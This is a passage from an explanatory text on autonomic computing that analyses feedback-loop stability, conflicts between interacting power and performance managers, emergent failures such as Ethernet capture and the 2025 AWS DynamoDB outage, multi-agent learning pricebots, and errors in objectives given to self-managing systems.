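Keeping a processor 50 percent busy satisfies the first requirement. Keeping customers happy does not, until someone chooses a measurement to represent it.

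The second requirement is easier to overlook because the designer does not set K directly. K depends on both the size of the adjustment and how strongly the system responds to it. Suppose the designer of an Apache manager expects ten extra worker processes to raise processor use by one point, and has the manager correct the whole error at every step. If ten workers actually raise it by 2.5 points, K is 2.5 instead of 1, and the error grows by half at each step even without delay. The goal and the control rule are both reasonable, but the wrong estimate of the server's response makes the system unstable.

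Diao and colleagues measured such a response on IBM's Lotus Domino e-mail server. Administrators wanted to control the number of requests in progress, y, and could do so by changing the maximum number of connected users, u. Both variables are differences from normal operation. The fitted model was

y(k) = 0.43·y(k−1) + 0.47·u(k−1)

with steps of one minute. Allowing 100 more users adds 47 requests after one minute, 67 after two and about 82 in the end. A manager that judged the change after one minute would conclude that it had done little more than half the job and would allow too many users. The sensor added a further delay, because it got its readings from a log file, so the team modeled it separately.

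A system's response to its controls can change after the designer has measured it. Abdelzaher and colleagues proposed that running systems keep testing the assumptions behind their control rules. For example, a manager that limits incoming requests assumes that processor use rises and falls with the number of requests. If that stopped being true, a check they called a "performance assert" would detect the change, so the system could act before the manager made matters worse.

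### A processor that ran slower than 3,000 MHz

When two managers control the same machine, each changes the response that the other depends on. Kephart, Chan and colleagues discovered this by accident while combining a performance manager with a power manager (*Coordinating multiple autonomic managers to achieve specified power-performance tradeoffs*, 2007).

The performance manager was WebSphere, which limited how many requests a server handled at once. The power manager kept the server's power use under a cap in watts, set by an administrator or a policy. To do this, a controller in the server's firmware adjusted the processor's clock frequency every 64 milliseconds. A server that needed less power than the cap ran at full speed.

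In the test, one server ran one web application for a fixed number of simulated clients under a fixed power cap of 100 watts. Nothing outside the system changed, so the team expected it to settle. Instead, processor use, clock frequency and other measurements swung widely throughout the experiment.

The cause was in how WebSphere estimated the work in each request. For a single application, its method amounts to

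cycles per request = busy fraction × clock frequency / requests per second

WebSphere then set its limit so that the processor would be 90 percent busy:

allowed requests per second = 0.9 × clock frequency / cycles per request

It always used the processor's standard 3,000 MHz as the value for clock frequency, but the power manager usually ran the processor at a slower, varying speed. The table traces one cycle with invented numbers, for requests that each take 60 million clock cycles.

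| What happens | True frequency (MHz) | Requests per second | Processor busy | Estimate using 3,000 MHz (million cycles) | Estimate using true frequency (million cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The power manager slows the processor to stay under the cap | 2,000 | 33 | 100% | 90 | 60 |
| WebSphere's estimate is too high, so it admits fewer requests | 2,000 | 30 | 90% | 90 | 60 |
| Power use falls, so the power manager speeds the processor up | 2,400 | 30 | 75% | 75 | 60 |
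| WebSphere's estimate falls, so it admits more requests | 2,400 | 36 | 90% | 75 | 60 |

The extra requests then raise power use above the cap, the power manager slows the processor again, and the cycle starts over.

Kephart and colleagues stopped the oscillation by having the power manager report the true frequency to WebSphere. With that one extra number, performance and power stayed steady over a long run. They thought finding the smallest set of data managers must exchange would be a general problem wherever different products had to work together.

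The equations suggest that the wrong frequency mattered because WebSphere fitted its estimate to the last five minutes of data. If it had used only its latest measurement, the error would have canceled out, because the frequency appears in both formulas. Instead, when the processor sped up, the estimate still reflected the slower speed, and WebSphere kept turning away requests that the server could have handled. Lacking the true frequency therefore had the same effect as a delay. An estimate based on the true frequency stays at 60 million cycles at any processor speed, so averaging it over five minutes does no harm.

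### Trading watts for milliseconds

Reporting the frequency made the two managers stable, but they still had no guidance about how much performance to give up in order to save power. For this, Kephart and colleagues defined a joint utility function:

U = V(RT) − ε × power

Here RT is the average response time and V(RT) is the value of performance. V is 1 for response times up to a target of 1,000 milliseconds and falls by 0.1 for every additional 100 milliseconds. This performance part followed WebSphere's template. The weight ε sets the value of saving one watt. At 0.01, saving one watt is worth 10 milliseconds of delay beyond the target, and at 0.05 it is worth 50.

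Only the power manager used the joint function. It chose a cap for each number of clients, while WebSphere managed performance as before, except that it now received the frequency. The two products did not need to negotiate, because the power manager's measurements already reflected WebSphere's response to a cap.

The team worked out one policy by hand, from measurements at 110 combinations of cap and number of clients, which took about a week. They derived two others by reinforcement learning, from 12 hours of data collected while the cap moved up and down at random, with a tendency to rise when responses were slow. They ran each policy for about ten hours on the same varying workload.

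| Policy | Weight on power | Average power (watts) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged | None | 104.9 | None |
| Handcrafted | 0.01 | 95.3 | 9.2% |
| Learned | 0.01 | 96.1 | 8.4% |
| Learned | 0.05 | 92.7 | 11.6% |

The best savings, 16 to 18 watts with around 18 clients, were more than half of what was possible. The server never used much less than 80 watts, so no policy could have saved more than about 30 watts at any moment. The 0.8-watt gap between the handcrafted policy and the learned one with the same weight is too small to matter in single runs on one server. The learned policy's main advantage is that it took far less work.

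The power savings came from slowing the server down when faster responses had no added value. At one point in the run, the unmanaged server used 109 watts and responded in about 350 milliseconds, while under the handcrafted policy it used 97 watts and responded in about 900 milliseconds. Kephart and colleagues called the second result strictly superior because the utility function gave both response times the same value.

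This is correct if users don't care about the difference. But an administrator who enters 1,000 milliseconds may mean the slowest acceptable response, and would much prefer 350. This distinction didn't matter while performance was the only objective, because the processor ran at full speed. Once the system had a second objective, it let response times rise as far as the first one allowed.

Under a different formula, the power manager would have kept the server fast. The WebSphere score that Whalley and colleagues described, (target − response time) / target, is 0.65 at 350 milliseconds and 0.10 at 900. Slowing the server would have lowered that score by 0.55, while the 12 watts saved, weighted at 0.01 per watt, would have added only 0.12.

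IBM's next experiment saved more energy by turning whole servers off. Das, Kephart and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomic Multi-Agent Management of Power and Performance in Data Centers*, added a coordinating agent that used a joint utility function to decide how many of three servers should run, then sent its decision to the performance and power managers. To guard against oscillation, the power manager could ignore commands to switch a server on or off if they came too close together. The team estimated that the system used 25.7 percent less energy over a week, and it met the response time target in 574 of 576 one-minute intervals. But the team simulated the switching, because servers took five to ten minutes to start, which was too slow for traffic replayed at ten times its real speed.

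The policy that the software derived from the utility function runs one server for fewer than 17 clients, two for 17 to 33, three for 34 to 56, and one again above 57. The team estimated that at the highest loads even three servers would be too slow to provide much utility, so saving electricity would be worth more. Unity's arbiter had abandoned its trading platform for the same reason. The experiment did not test the rule for the highest loads because the workload never went above 56 clients.

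### Two ways to save energy that wasted it together

*Integrating Adaptive Components* (Heo, Henriksson and colleagues, 2007) studied two policies that each saved energy in a farm of 17 web servers. One slowed processors when responses were fast enough. The other turned machines off when responses were fast and on when they were slow. When both policies ran together, the farm used more energy than with either alone.

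Abdelzaher, a coauthor of that study, and colleagues explain the interaction. When the first policy slows the processors, responses take longer. The second policy then turns on more machines, as it would if there were too few. Responses become faster, so the first policy can slow the processors further. The farm ends up with many machines running slowly.

This wastes energy because a machine draws a lot of power just by being on. Suppose each machine uses 80 watts regardless of speed, plus up to 40 watts in proportion to the cube of its speed. Four machines at full speed use 480 watts. Eight machines at half speed do the same work but use 8 × (80 + 5), or 680 watts.

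Lecture slides by Abdelzaher (2008), in *Energy Management and Adaptive Behavior*, show how to look for such conflicts before running the system. The designer draws an arrow from each quantity to every quantity it affects, and marks the arrow plus if the two move in the same direction and minus if they move in opposite directions. Multiplying the signs around a closed loop shows whether a change reinforces itself (plus) or counteracts itself (minus), and stable control requires a minus.

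One of the examples combines the policy that slows processors with admission control, which turns requests away when responses are slow. Around the loop that joins them, the signs are:

- Higher processor use leads to a higher frequency (plus).
- A higher frequency leads to shorter delays (minus).
- Longer delays lead to fewer admitted requests (minus).
- More admitted requests lead to higher processor use (plus).

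The product of the signs is positive, although each policy forms a negative loop when it runs alone. On a lightly used server, the first policy lowers the processor frequency, delays grow, admission control turns requests away, and the server becomes even less busy. The cycle can continue until the server does very little work. Neither policy would detect this as a failure, because they are meant to control only delay and energy use.

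People can also be part of a reinforcing loop. In *Falling off the cliff*, Coady, Cox and colleagues (2005) describe local telephone switches during emergencies. Callers who don't get through hang up and redial, which worsens and prolongs the overload. Telephone companies therefore handle the newest calls first during an overload, so that more callers get an answer promptly and fewer redial.

In the server farm, both policies counteract changes in delay, and so does their combination, but these signs alone do not determine whether the system is stable. Abdelzaher classed the combination as potentially unstable, and the simple loop at the start of this section shows one way that can happen. Two managers that each remove 60 percent of the same error act like one manager with a K of 1.2. With one step of delay in the loop, each would settle by itself, but together they produce the growing swings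 in the table's third column.

The team's solution was to give both policies one objective, which was to minimize the farm's total power while keeping delay under a limit. The farm had three tiers, for web pages, application programs and the database. From a simple model of power and delay, the team derived a condition that the best settings should satisfy. The quantity

Γ = λ⁴(1 − U)² / (m³U⁴)

should be the same in every tier, where λ is the tier's workload, m its number of machines and U the fraction of time they are busy. A low Γ means that a tier is overloaded compared with the others. For example, a tier with a workload of 4 has a Γ of 0.2 if five machines are 80 percent busy, and 2 if eight machines are 50 percent busy.

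The model was only approximate, so the team did not use it to calculate the settings directly. If responses are too slow, a controller picks the tier with the lowest Γ, and otherwise the one with the highest. It tries nearby combinations of speed and number of machines for that tier, chooses the one that brings Γ closer to the average at the lowest total power, and then measures again. In effect, the team turned an optimization problem with no target into a feedback problem with one. In the team's tests, this joint policy used less power than either policy alone or the two combined without coordination.

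### Five nested controllers

Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues (2008), in *No “Power” Struggles*, coordinated five kinds of power controller that companies could already buy. An efficiency controller on each server slows the processor when it is underused. A server manager also changes the processor's speed, but to stay within a power budget. An enclosure manager and a group manager divide larger budgets among many servers. A fifth controller moves virtual machines (software copies of computers) onto fewer servers and turns off the servers left empty.

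The efficiency controller and the server manager can easily conflict, because both set the same processor's speed. If the server manager slows the processor to keep it from overheating, the processor becomes busier, and the efficiency controller may respond by speeding it up again. When the team ran the two without coordination on a real server under sustained heavy load, the server overheated and went into thermal failover.

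The controller that moves virtual machines can start a different cycle. When the power managers slow a server down, it does less work, and the controller can wrongly treat the drop as spare capacity. It then adds more virtual machines to a server that is already over its power budget.

The team solved this by nesting the controllers, so that each one sets the target of the one below it. When a server uses too much power, the server manager now raises the efficiency controller's target for how busy the processor should be, for example from 75 to 90 percent, instead of changing the processor's speed directly. The efficiency controller slows the processor to reach the new target, which reduces power use. The enclosure and group managers set power budgets for the server managers, and a server that receives several budgets uses the smallest.

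Each layer also runs less often than the one below. The efficiency controller acts at every time step, the server manager every 5 steps, the enclosure manager every 25, the group manager every 50 and the fifth controller every 500. By the time the server manager acts again, the efficiency controller should have reached its last target, so there is no leftover delay. In that case, each action of the server manager multiplies its error by

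1 − cβ

where β is how far it moves the target for each watt of error, and c is how many watts each unit of movement saves. This is the simple loop without delay, with K equal to cβ, so it settles if cβ is between 0 and 2. The proof assumes that the workload changes slowly and that processors can run at any speed, whereas the real ones had five or six settings.

The team tested the design in simulations based on usage records from 180 servers at nine companies. Their standard budgets capped each server at 10 percent below its maximum power, and the tightest capped it at 20 percent below. Groups of servers had stricter limits.

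| Server type and budgets | Controllers | Power saved | Performance lost | Server budget violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade A, standard | Coordinated | 64% | 3% | 5% |
| Blade A, standard | Uncoordinated | 72% | 12% | 8% |
| Blade A, tightest | Coordinated | 46% | 2% | 2% |
| Blade A, tightest | Uncoordinated | 73% | 13% | 28% |
| Server B, standard | Coordinated | 57% | 6% | 7% |
| Server B, standard | Uncoordinated | 63% | 19% | 1% |

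The uncoordinated controllers saved more power than the coordinated ones in every case, but they did so by leaving more work undone. An administrator who looked only at the electricity bill would have preferred them. With tight budgets on Blade A, they also far more often broke the limits that protect servers from overheating. On Server B, however, they broke fewer server budgets than the coordinated controllers did.

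The simulation probably understates the danger of poor coordination because it dropped any work that a slowed server could not finish. In a real system, that work would wait in a queue and add to the load later. The server that overheated in the laboratory also points to this danger, although it was only one machine.

### Choosing among the remedies

These studies used four remedies: sharing information, separating time scales, nesting controllers and giving managers a joint objective. The IBM and Hewlett-Packard teams both rejected a central controller for everything as impractical, because data centers buy management products from different companies.

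Sharing information is the easiest remedy, and it works when a manager has wrong information about the system. WebSphere needed only the true clock frequency. Raghavendra and colleagues also corrected for clock speed, because a server that is 100 percent busy at its lowest speed has room for more work, while one that is 100 percent busy at full speed does not. When they removed the correction, power savings fell from 64 to 56 percent on Blade A and from 57 to 44 percent on Server B. Better information about delay would not have helped Heo's server farm much, because both policies already had that information and the trouble was that both were acting to correct the delay.

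Separate time scales make a loop easier to analyze, since the slower manager can treat the faster one as already settled, but they do not prevent oscillation by themselves. IBM's power controller acted every 64 milliseconds and WebSphere used five minutes of data, a much wider separation than in the Hewlett-Packard design, and the two still oscillated. Changing how often the lower controllers acted also made little difference in the Hewlett-Packard simulations, though these had no queues and so were a weak test of timing. Separation also makes the upper layers respond slowly.

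Nesting prevents managers from overwriting each other's settings. It also fixes an order of priority, since the server manager can always make the efficiency controller accept a slower processor. This is right for a limit that prevents overheating, but less suitable when neither goal should always win, as with response time and electricity costs. Nesting also requires the makers of each product to let other products change its targets, which Raghavendra and colleagues thought would take only small changes.

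Only a joint objective can determine how much performance to give up to save a watt. Someone has to choose that trade-off, and the managers need a model of how their settings affect performance and power. A joint objective also does not remove oscillation. Kephart and colleagues had to report the true frequency before they could use their utility function, because even the best power cap would not have corrected WebSphere's estimates.

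A sensible order is therefore to correct the information each manager has, then make sure that no two managers make conflicting changes to the same setting, and then tune the trade-off. The first two steps are engineering problems with definite answers, while the last depends on what people want. Companies were slow to adopt this kind of coordination. According to *Dynamo*, a later paper on Facebook's data centers, most earlier work on limiting power covered single servers or small groups, which decided their actions "locally in isolation".

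All of these remedies also depend on someone noticing that two loops are connected. A designer can draw the arrows for two policies on one page, but larger systems have many more loops, and Abdelzaher and colleagues listed tools for analyzing interactions between loops as an open research problem.

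## Emergent behavior in systems with many managers

Emergent behavior is behavior of a whole system that is hard to predict from its individual parts. LibreTexts' *War Stories* gives an example from a computer network shaped like a tree. A broadcast, or message addressed to everyone, traveled up to the root, which sent it down all the branches. If someone had unplugged a cable, the message bounced off the loose end, came back looking like a new broadcast, and went up to the root again. This repeated as fast as the network could carry it. The broadcasts worked as designed, and loose cables normally produce echoes, but together they could flood the network.

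In an emergent failure, every component can meet its own specification and the goals can be compatible, yet the combination does something nobody planned. A component with an ordinary bug does not do what its designers specified, and they can find the fault by testing it. In a goal conflict, the system cannot satisfy all its policies, and a person has to choose between them. Engineers can predict a known instability, such as a feedback loop that corrects too strongly, with a standard calculation. Whether a failure counts as emergent therefore depends on what people already know. The oscillation between WebSphere and the power manager surprised IBM's team, but an engineer who has read their paper would know to check for it.

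### Predicting the whole, and designing it

The founders of autonomic computing both hoped for and feared emergent behavior. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess expected self-management to come at least as much from interactions among elements as from what each element did internally, and compared this to the social intelligence of an ant colony. They expected separate products to handle self-healing and the other three aims at first, but thought all four would eventually become emergent properties of a general architecture.

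The same article treated emergent behavior as a central scientific problem for the program. Predicting global behavior from local behavior is hard partly because managers can interact in so many combinations. Engineers can test a hundred managers individually with a hundred tests, but those managers form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, any of which may behave differently under a different workload. Kephart and Chess thought it would be virtually impossible to build test systems as large and complex as real ones, so they suggested trying out new elements in the live system, alongside trusted elements that did similar work.

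Designers face an even harder problem, because they start from the global result they want and must find local rules that will produce it. Kephart and Chess called this "highly nontrivial" because emergent behavior is nonlinear, so a small change to a local rule can have a large effect on the whole system, or none. Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute had searched for rules for simple grids of cells using genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary and select candidate solutions. But this method fixes the rules at design time, while an autonomic system meets conditions that nobody knows until it is running.

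### Deriving individual goals from a global one

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), at NASA's Ames Research Center, tried to derive the local goals mathematically in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*. They started with one measure of the whole system's performance, then chose a goal for each agent so that agents pursuing their own goals would raise that measure.

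They tested this on a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur published in 1994. People want to go to a bar only if it won't be too crowded. If most of them expect a quiet night, they go, and the bar is packed. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains that they therefore can't all predict the attendance correctly.

In the NASA version, 168 software agents each picked one of seven nights every week. A night with x agents was worth

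x · e^(−x/6)

to the system as a whole. This is highest, at 2.21, when six agents come, while a nearly empty bar and a packed one are both worth little. The seven nights have only 42 good places, so the best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total of 13.2. If the agents spread out evenly, 24 to a night, the total is only 3.1.

Each agent estimated the reward for every night from its own past visits. It picked nights at random but increasingly favored those with high estimates. The team tried three kinds of reward.

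| Each agent's reward | Weekly total in a typical run, after 2,000 weeks | Weeks needed to reach the best total |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share of its night's value | 3.25 | Never (results got worse over time) |
| The value of the whole week | 6.01 | 6,500 |
| The difference the agent makes | 13.05 | Fewer than 220 |

Equal shares did worst, even though they add up exactly to the system's total. An agent on the night with 132 visitors has a share of practically zero. If it moves to a night with six others, its share rises to e^(−7/6), or 0.31, but the seventh visitor lowers that night's value from 2.207 to 2.180. Every agent on the crowded night has the same incentive to move, and they keep moving until all seven nights are overcrowded.

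Rewarding each agent with the value of the whole week removes this incentive, but the agents learn slowly. Each agent's reward depends on what 167 others did, so the effect of its own choice is hard to detect.

Wolpert and colleagues called the third reward "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. Each agent's reward is the system's total minus what the total would be without that agent. The agent on the crowded night would get 2.180 − 2.207, or −0.027, if it moved and practically zero if it stayed, so it stays. The subtraction also cancels most of the effect of what the other agents did, which is why learning was so much faster. An agent needs to know only the attendance on the night it went, not the attendance for the whole week.

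This is an impressive result on an artificial problem, but the method needs a formula for the global goal, and any fault in that formula carries over to the result. The best arrangement here leaves 132 of 168 agents in a severely overcrowded bar every week, because the formula assigns zero value to an overcrowded night however many agents attend. An administrator might object to that, just as the owner of Unity's trading platform might have objected to losing every server.

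The method also requires one designer to set every agent's reward. Weyns, Malek and Andersson (2010), in *On Decentralized Self-Adaptation*, pointed out that in a decentralized system, each managing unit knows only part of the system and may have private goals that conflict with other units' goals. IBM's architecture offered little help with this because, although its managers could form a hierarchy and share information, they had no explicit support for interacting as peers, according to Weyns and colleagues.

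### Price-setting agents that never quite settled

The agents in the bar settled down, but agents that learn at the same time often have no guarantee of doing so. Q-learning, a close relative of the method that Unity's learner used, provably finds the best policy if the environment is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same range of results. Sridharan and Tesauro explain in *Multi-Agent Q-Learning and Regression Trees for Automated Pricing Decisions* that several learners break this condition because each one changes the others' environment. For example, one manager may learn to take spare servers at noon just as another learns to reserve them at eleven.

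IBM researchers had studied this in simulated markets before the autonomic program began. *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) describes pricebots, programs that set a seller's prices automatically. Five sellers offered the same product, which cost nothing to make. A quarter of the buyers checked one seller's price, a quarter compared two, and half compared all five. The most a buyer would pay varied evenly between 0 and 1.

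Some pricebots did not learn and chose the most profitable price given their rivals' current prices. When all five did this, they undercut one another until the price fell to about 0.02, when it jumped to 0.5 and the cycle began again. The cheapest seller gets all the buyers who compare five prices, two fifths of those who compare two and a fifth of those who check one, or 65 percent of the market. At a price of 0.0196, 98 percent of these buyers are willing to buy, so the seller earns 0.65 × 0.98 × 0.0196, or 0.0125 per buyer in the market. A seller that charges 0.5 gets only a fifth of the buyers who check one price, or 5 percent of the market, and half of them are willing to buy. It earns 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 0.0125. Below 0.0196, a seller therefore earns more by raising its price to 0.5 than by cutting it again, but the others can then profitably undercut the new price.

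A much simpler pricebot used no information about buyers or rivals. It kept moving its price in one direction until profits fell, then reversed. Five of these earned 0.0387 each on average, compared with 0.0337 for the five better-informed ones. But a single better-informed pricebot among four simple ones earned 0.0690, so every seller had a reason to switch to the better-informed kind, even though they would all have earned less if they all switched.

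Kephart and colleagues then had two sellers use Q-learning to estimate the long-run profit from each price they could charge in response to their rival's. When the sellers gave little weight to future profits, they typically settled on matching policies. When they gave the future more weight, they nearly settled on different policies, one with a clear advantage, but both policies kept shifting slightly.

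Kephart and Tesauro (2000), in *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*, derived both outcomes analytically for two identical pricebots. In the symmetric outcome, the gap between each learner's predicted and actual returns is zero, so their policies stay fixed. In the asymmetric outcome, which has no counterpart in single-agent Q-learning, the gap is small but never disappears, and the learners keep adjusting to each other.

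This didn't hurt the sellers. In one such run, the two learners earned averages of 0.125 and 0.117, compared with 0.089 each for two pricebots that considered only immediate profit. Buyers were worse off, because prices never fell below 0.44, close to what a monopolist would charge. Whether the outcome counts as misbehavior therefore depends on whether it is judged by the sellers' goals or the buyers'. Convergence doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In Tai's (2026) simulation of bidding for defense contracts, Q-learning algorithms converged to prices above the competitive level.

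Learners can still do well without a guarantee. Unity's two trading applications learned at the same time and did about as well as the queueing model.

### Mogul's catalogue of misbehavior

In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul proposed studying harmful emergence as its own subject and called for better ways to anticipate, detect, diagnose and reduce it. Gomez (2009) and fellow students in a Brown University course summarized the paper's proposals and examples in *11/3 Reviews*. Mogul wanted separate classifications of emergent misbehavior and its typical causes. His examples came from engineering as well as computing, and included London's Millennium Footbridge, which swayed under the people walking across it. Two of the computing examples, Ethernet capture and route flap damping, are simple enough to work through.

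Computers on an early Ethernet network shared one cable. If two of them transmitted at once, their messages collided, and each waited a random number of time slots before trying again. The sender picked 0 or 1 after a message's first collision, a number from 0 to 3 after the second, from 0 to 7 after the third, and so on, so computers waited longer on average when the cable was busy.

Suppose computers A and B both have many messages to send. They collide, A draws 0 and B draws 1, so A goes first. A's next message then collides with B's old one. This is the first collision for A's message, so A draws from 0 and 1. It is the second for B's, so B draws from 0 to 3. A goes first with probability 5/8 and B with probability 1/8, and otherwise they collide again. If A wins, B draws from 0 to 7 after the next collision, and the probabilities become 13/16 and 1/16. Each win makes the next one more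 likely, so A can keep the cable for a long time even though both computers are working properly and following the same rule.

Internet routers exchange information about which paths lead to which networks. A route that keeps failing and recovering causes a stream of updates, so a router that uses route flap damping adds a penalty for each change and ignores the route while the penalty is high. Suppose each change adds 1,000 points, the penalty halves every 15 minutes, and the router ignores a route above 2,000 points until it falls below 750. A single change should not make the router ignore the route. But when a route fails, nearby routers may try several alternative paths in turn and announce each one. A distant router that receives four changes in quick succession adds 4,000 points and ignores the route for 36 minutes, even if the original fault lasted only seconds. The search for alternative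 paths, which makes the internet more reliable, has triggered the damping that protects routers from overload.

Gomez objected that Mogul had supported the case only with anecdotes. The anecdotes are good evidence that such failures happen in real systems, but they don't show how common the failures are.

Another of the students, James Tavares, reported Mogul's argument that declarative systems might be more prone to emergent behavior. In a declarative system, people specify the result and leave the steps to the software, as they do with goal policies and utility functions. Tavares wondered whether such systems might also be easier to protect, because the software often has more than one way to achieve the result. Both points are plausible, since a manager that chooses its own actions is harder for the designers of other managers to predict, but it has alternatives if someone detects the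 problem and tells it which actions to avoid.

### Emergent or merely unexpected

Tavares's usual reaction to Mogul's examples was "that's a bad design; someone should fix that bug". John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, raised the same doubt in his slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*. He asked whether such failures were emergent or just unexpected, and answered that they were probably just unexpected.

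Rushby argues that emergence depends on the model people use. Traffic jams look emergent in a model of individual cars on an open road. Once the modeler adds the rule that fast cars cannot overtake in heavy traffic and have to brake, the model predicts jams. Similarly, a few lines of probability predict Ethernet capture. According to the student reviews, Mogul defined emergent behavior as behavior that nobody can predict by analyzing anything simpler than the whole system. By that definition, Ethernet capture is no longer emergent, and hardly any failure would be once someone had explained it.

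Rushby attributed these failures to ignorance and described how it can cause even careful verification to miss problems. Engineers may prove that components A and B together have one property, and that A and C together have another, without considering that a failure in C could disturb A and B. Route flap damping fits this description, because the search for new paths disturbs a rule meant for unreliable routes. Engineers may also prove everything they set out to prove but leave out a requirement. Ethernet's rule resolved collisions well but did not ensure that computers took fair turns.

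Rushby is right that the failures are not mysterious, and "unexpected" is the more accurate word. The idea of emergence still helps engineers decide where to look. Testing one Ethernet card, however thoroughly, will not reveal capture, which requires at least two busy computers. Rushby also allowed that in very complicated systems it may help to treat such failures as a separate kind. The slides recommend separating components so that they can interact only through intended channels, monitoring the assumptions each makes about the others, and designing systems to recover from surprises. They also consider giving components more autonomy, which makes them less dependent on one another, but intelligent components may then frustrate the goals of the whole system.

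### Automation in the cloud

Gomez also objected that ants and drivers act without knowing what the whole system is doing, while software has an author who generally has a global view. If so, an architect who fails to predict a system's behavior has simply built a buggy system. This argument is reasonable for a single program, but less so for cloud computing, where companies run their software on machines and services that belong to others.

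In *Icebergs in the Clouds*, Ford (2012) imagined a company that shifts traffic between two rented servers every minute, depending on which responds faster. Unknown to the company, the cloud provider also adjusts each processor's speed every minute to save power. Each controller is stable alone, but together they overcorrect until all the traffic swings back and forth between the servers, which halves the system's capacity. IBM's team fixed a similar oscillation because it could examine both managers. Ford worried that nobody can do this in the cloud, since providers compete partly on how they allocate resources and have good reason to keep the details secret. Ford called the paper speculative and the example perhaps contrived.

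A large failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 showed that automation can interact badly even when one company owns all of it. The failure began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes plans listing which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans. The copies work independently in separate locations so that if one fails, the others can continue.

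Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. Late on October 19, one Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. Just then, the slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new plan with its old one at DynamoDB's main address. The second Enactor then deleted the old plan as obsolete, although it was now in use, which left the address with no machines behind it. This also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so people had to fix it by hand.

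Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but disruption continued for almost 12 hours more because other automated systems had trouble recovering. One of these manages the physical servers that run AWS customers' virtual machines. It has to renew a lease on each server every few minutes, and many leases had expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, so many leases needed renewing that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers got the system working again by limiting new work and restarting machines.

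During a disruption at AWS, a backlog formed in the system that connects new virtual machines to the network. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, then ran health checks on new machines that were not yet connected. Some checks failed although the machines were sound, so the load balancers took those machines out of service and returned them after the next successful check. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered automatic failovers that removed more capacity. Engineers ended this part of the disruption by switching off the automatic failovers.

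AWS called the original fault a latent race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. This was a bug, though testing a single Enactor would not have revealed it. The later stages are closer to what Mogul had in mind. Retrying a failed lease and removing a machine that fails its health check are normally good rules, but they made matters worse while so many other systems were recovering.

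AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. This limit does not depend on why the checks fail, so it should also help with interactions that AWS's engineers have not foreseen. However, it would also keep some broken machines in service longer when many really fail at once.

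## Missing and mistaken objectives

A system can be stable, well coordinated and free of conflicts and still do the wrong thing because people gave it a faulty objective. They may have left out something they care about, stated it wrongly, measured it by a poor proxy, or kept an objective that is no longer right. Telling these errors apart helps because a check that catches one often misses the others.

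### Four kinds of error

Kephart's database, which maximizes queries per second although the business needs some types of query more than others, is an example of omission.

Suppose an order takes 10 milliseconds of processor time and a catalog search takes 1. Every second, 60 orders and 600 searches arrive, which would take 1,200 milliseconds, but the processor has only 1,000. A database that maximizes the number of queries it answers will answer all the searches and 40 of the orders, for a total of 640. If an order earns a dollar and a search earns a cent, these queries earn $46. Answering every order and 400 searches would earn $64, but the database would record a 28 percent drop in performance because it had answered only 460 queries. A high query count also gives people less reason to check whether the objective is missing something.

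IBM's early allocation schemes left out the cost of moving a server between applications. Walsh and colleagues defined this cost as the business value lost during the move, and expected it to complicate both the models and the optimization considerably. If a server earns 100 points a minute and would earn 110 elsewhere, an arbiter that ignores switching costs moves it at once. But if the server earns nothing during a four-minute move, the company needs 44 minutes from the start of the move to break even. If demand changes again after 30 minutes, the company has lost 140 points. Leaving out the switching cost did little harm in Unity, where servers switched almost instantly, but the same equations would have been wrong for WebSphere and Tivoli. An omission can therefore be harmless until someone reuses the objective in another system. The trading application also lost its servers through an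 omission, because nobody had entered a value for staying online.

An administrator makes a mistake in an objective when the policy includes the right quantity but with the wrong number or form. The simplest case is typing 5 percent instead of 50. IBM's power-saving experiment arguably contained a subtler error of form, because its objective gave all response times under a second the same value.

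A system can fail to meet a correctly stated objective if it relies on a poor proxy. *RELAX* (Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues, 2010) describes a planned smart home for Mary, a 65-year-old who has to drink enough. Sensors in Mary's cups measure how much liquid leaves them, and some cups also detect spills. But Mary sometimes waters the flowers with a cup, which the sensors would count as drinking. The planners therefore added sensors in the faucets and the toilet. Each sensor corrects for one difference between what the system measures and what people want, but only if someone has thought of that difference.

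Objectives that were correct when written can also go out of date. Whittle and colleagues mention a space probe whose requirements may change mid-flight because scientists want to pursue an opportunity its designers did not foresee. Kephart noted that optimization software can make this problem worse, because many traditional methods assume that the objective function stays the same and never sample it again.

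A range check can catch a typing error, and an independent measurement can expose a poor proxy. A review date would at least prompt someone to reconsider an old objective. Missing objectives are the hardest to find because the system measures nothing that would show the problem. People usually have to see the result and object.

### Fewer errors with larger effects

*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* claimed that self-management would greatly reduce human error but greatly magnify the consequences of any error people made in specifying goals. The argument is that a self-managing system takes over most of the detailed work in which people now make mistakes, but people still have to write the goals and will get some of them wrong. Each goal governs a great many actions, and a faulty one is hard to trace and correct because it affects the system only indirectly, through the configurations that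 autonomic managers derive from it.

The first premise has decent support. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, cite studies that attribute roughly 20 to 50 percent of system outages to operator error. A system that configures itself gives operators fewer chances to make mistakes, though its own software may have faults. There is little doubt about the second premise, since administrators had trouble with even a rule about patches.

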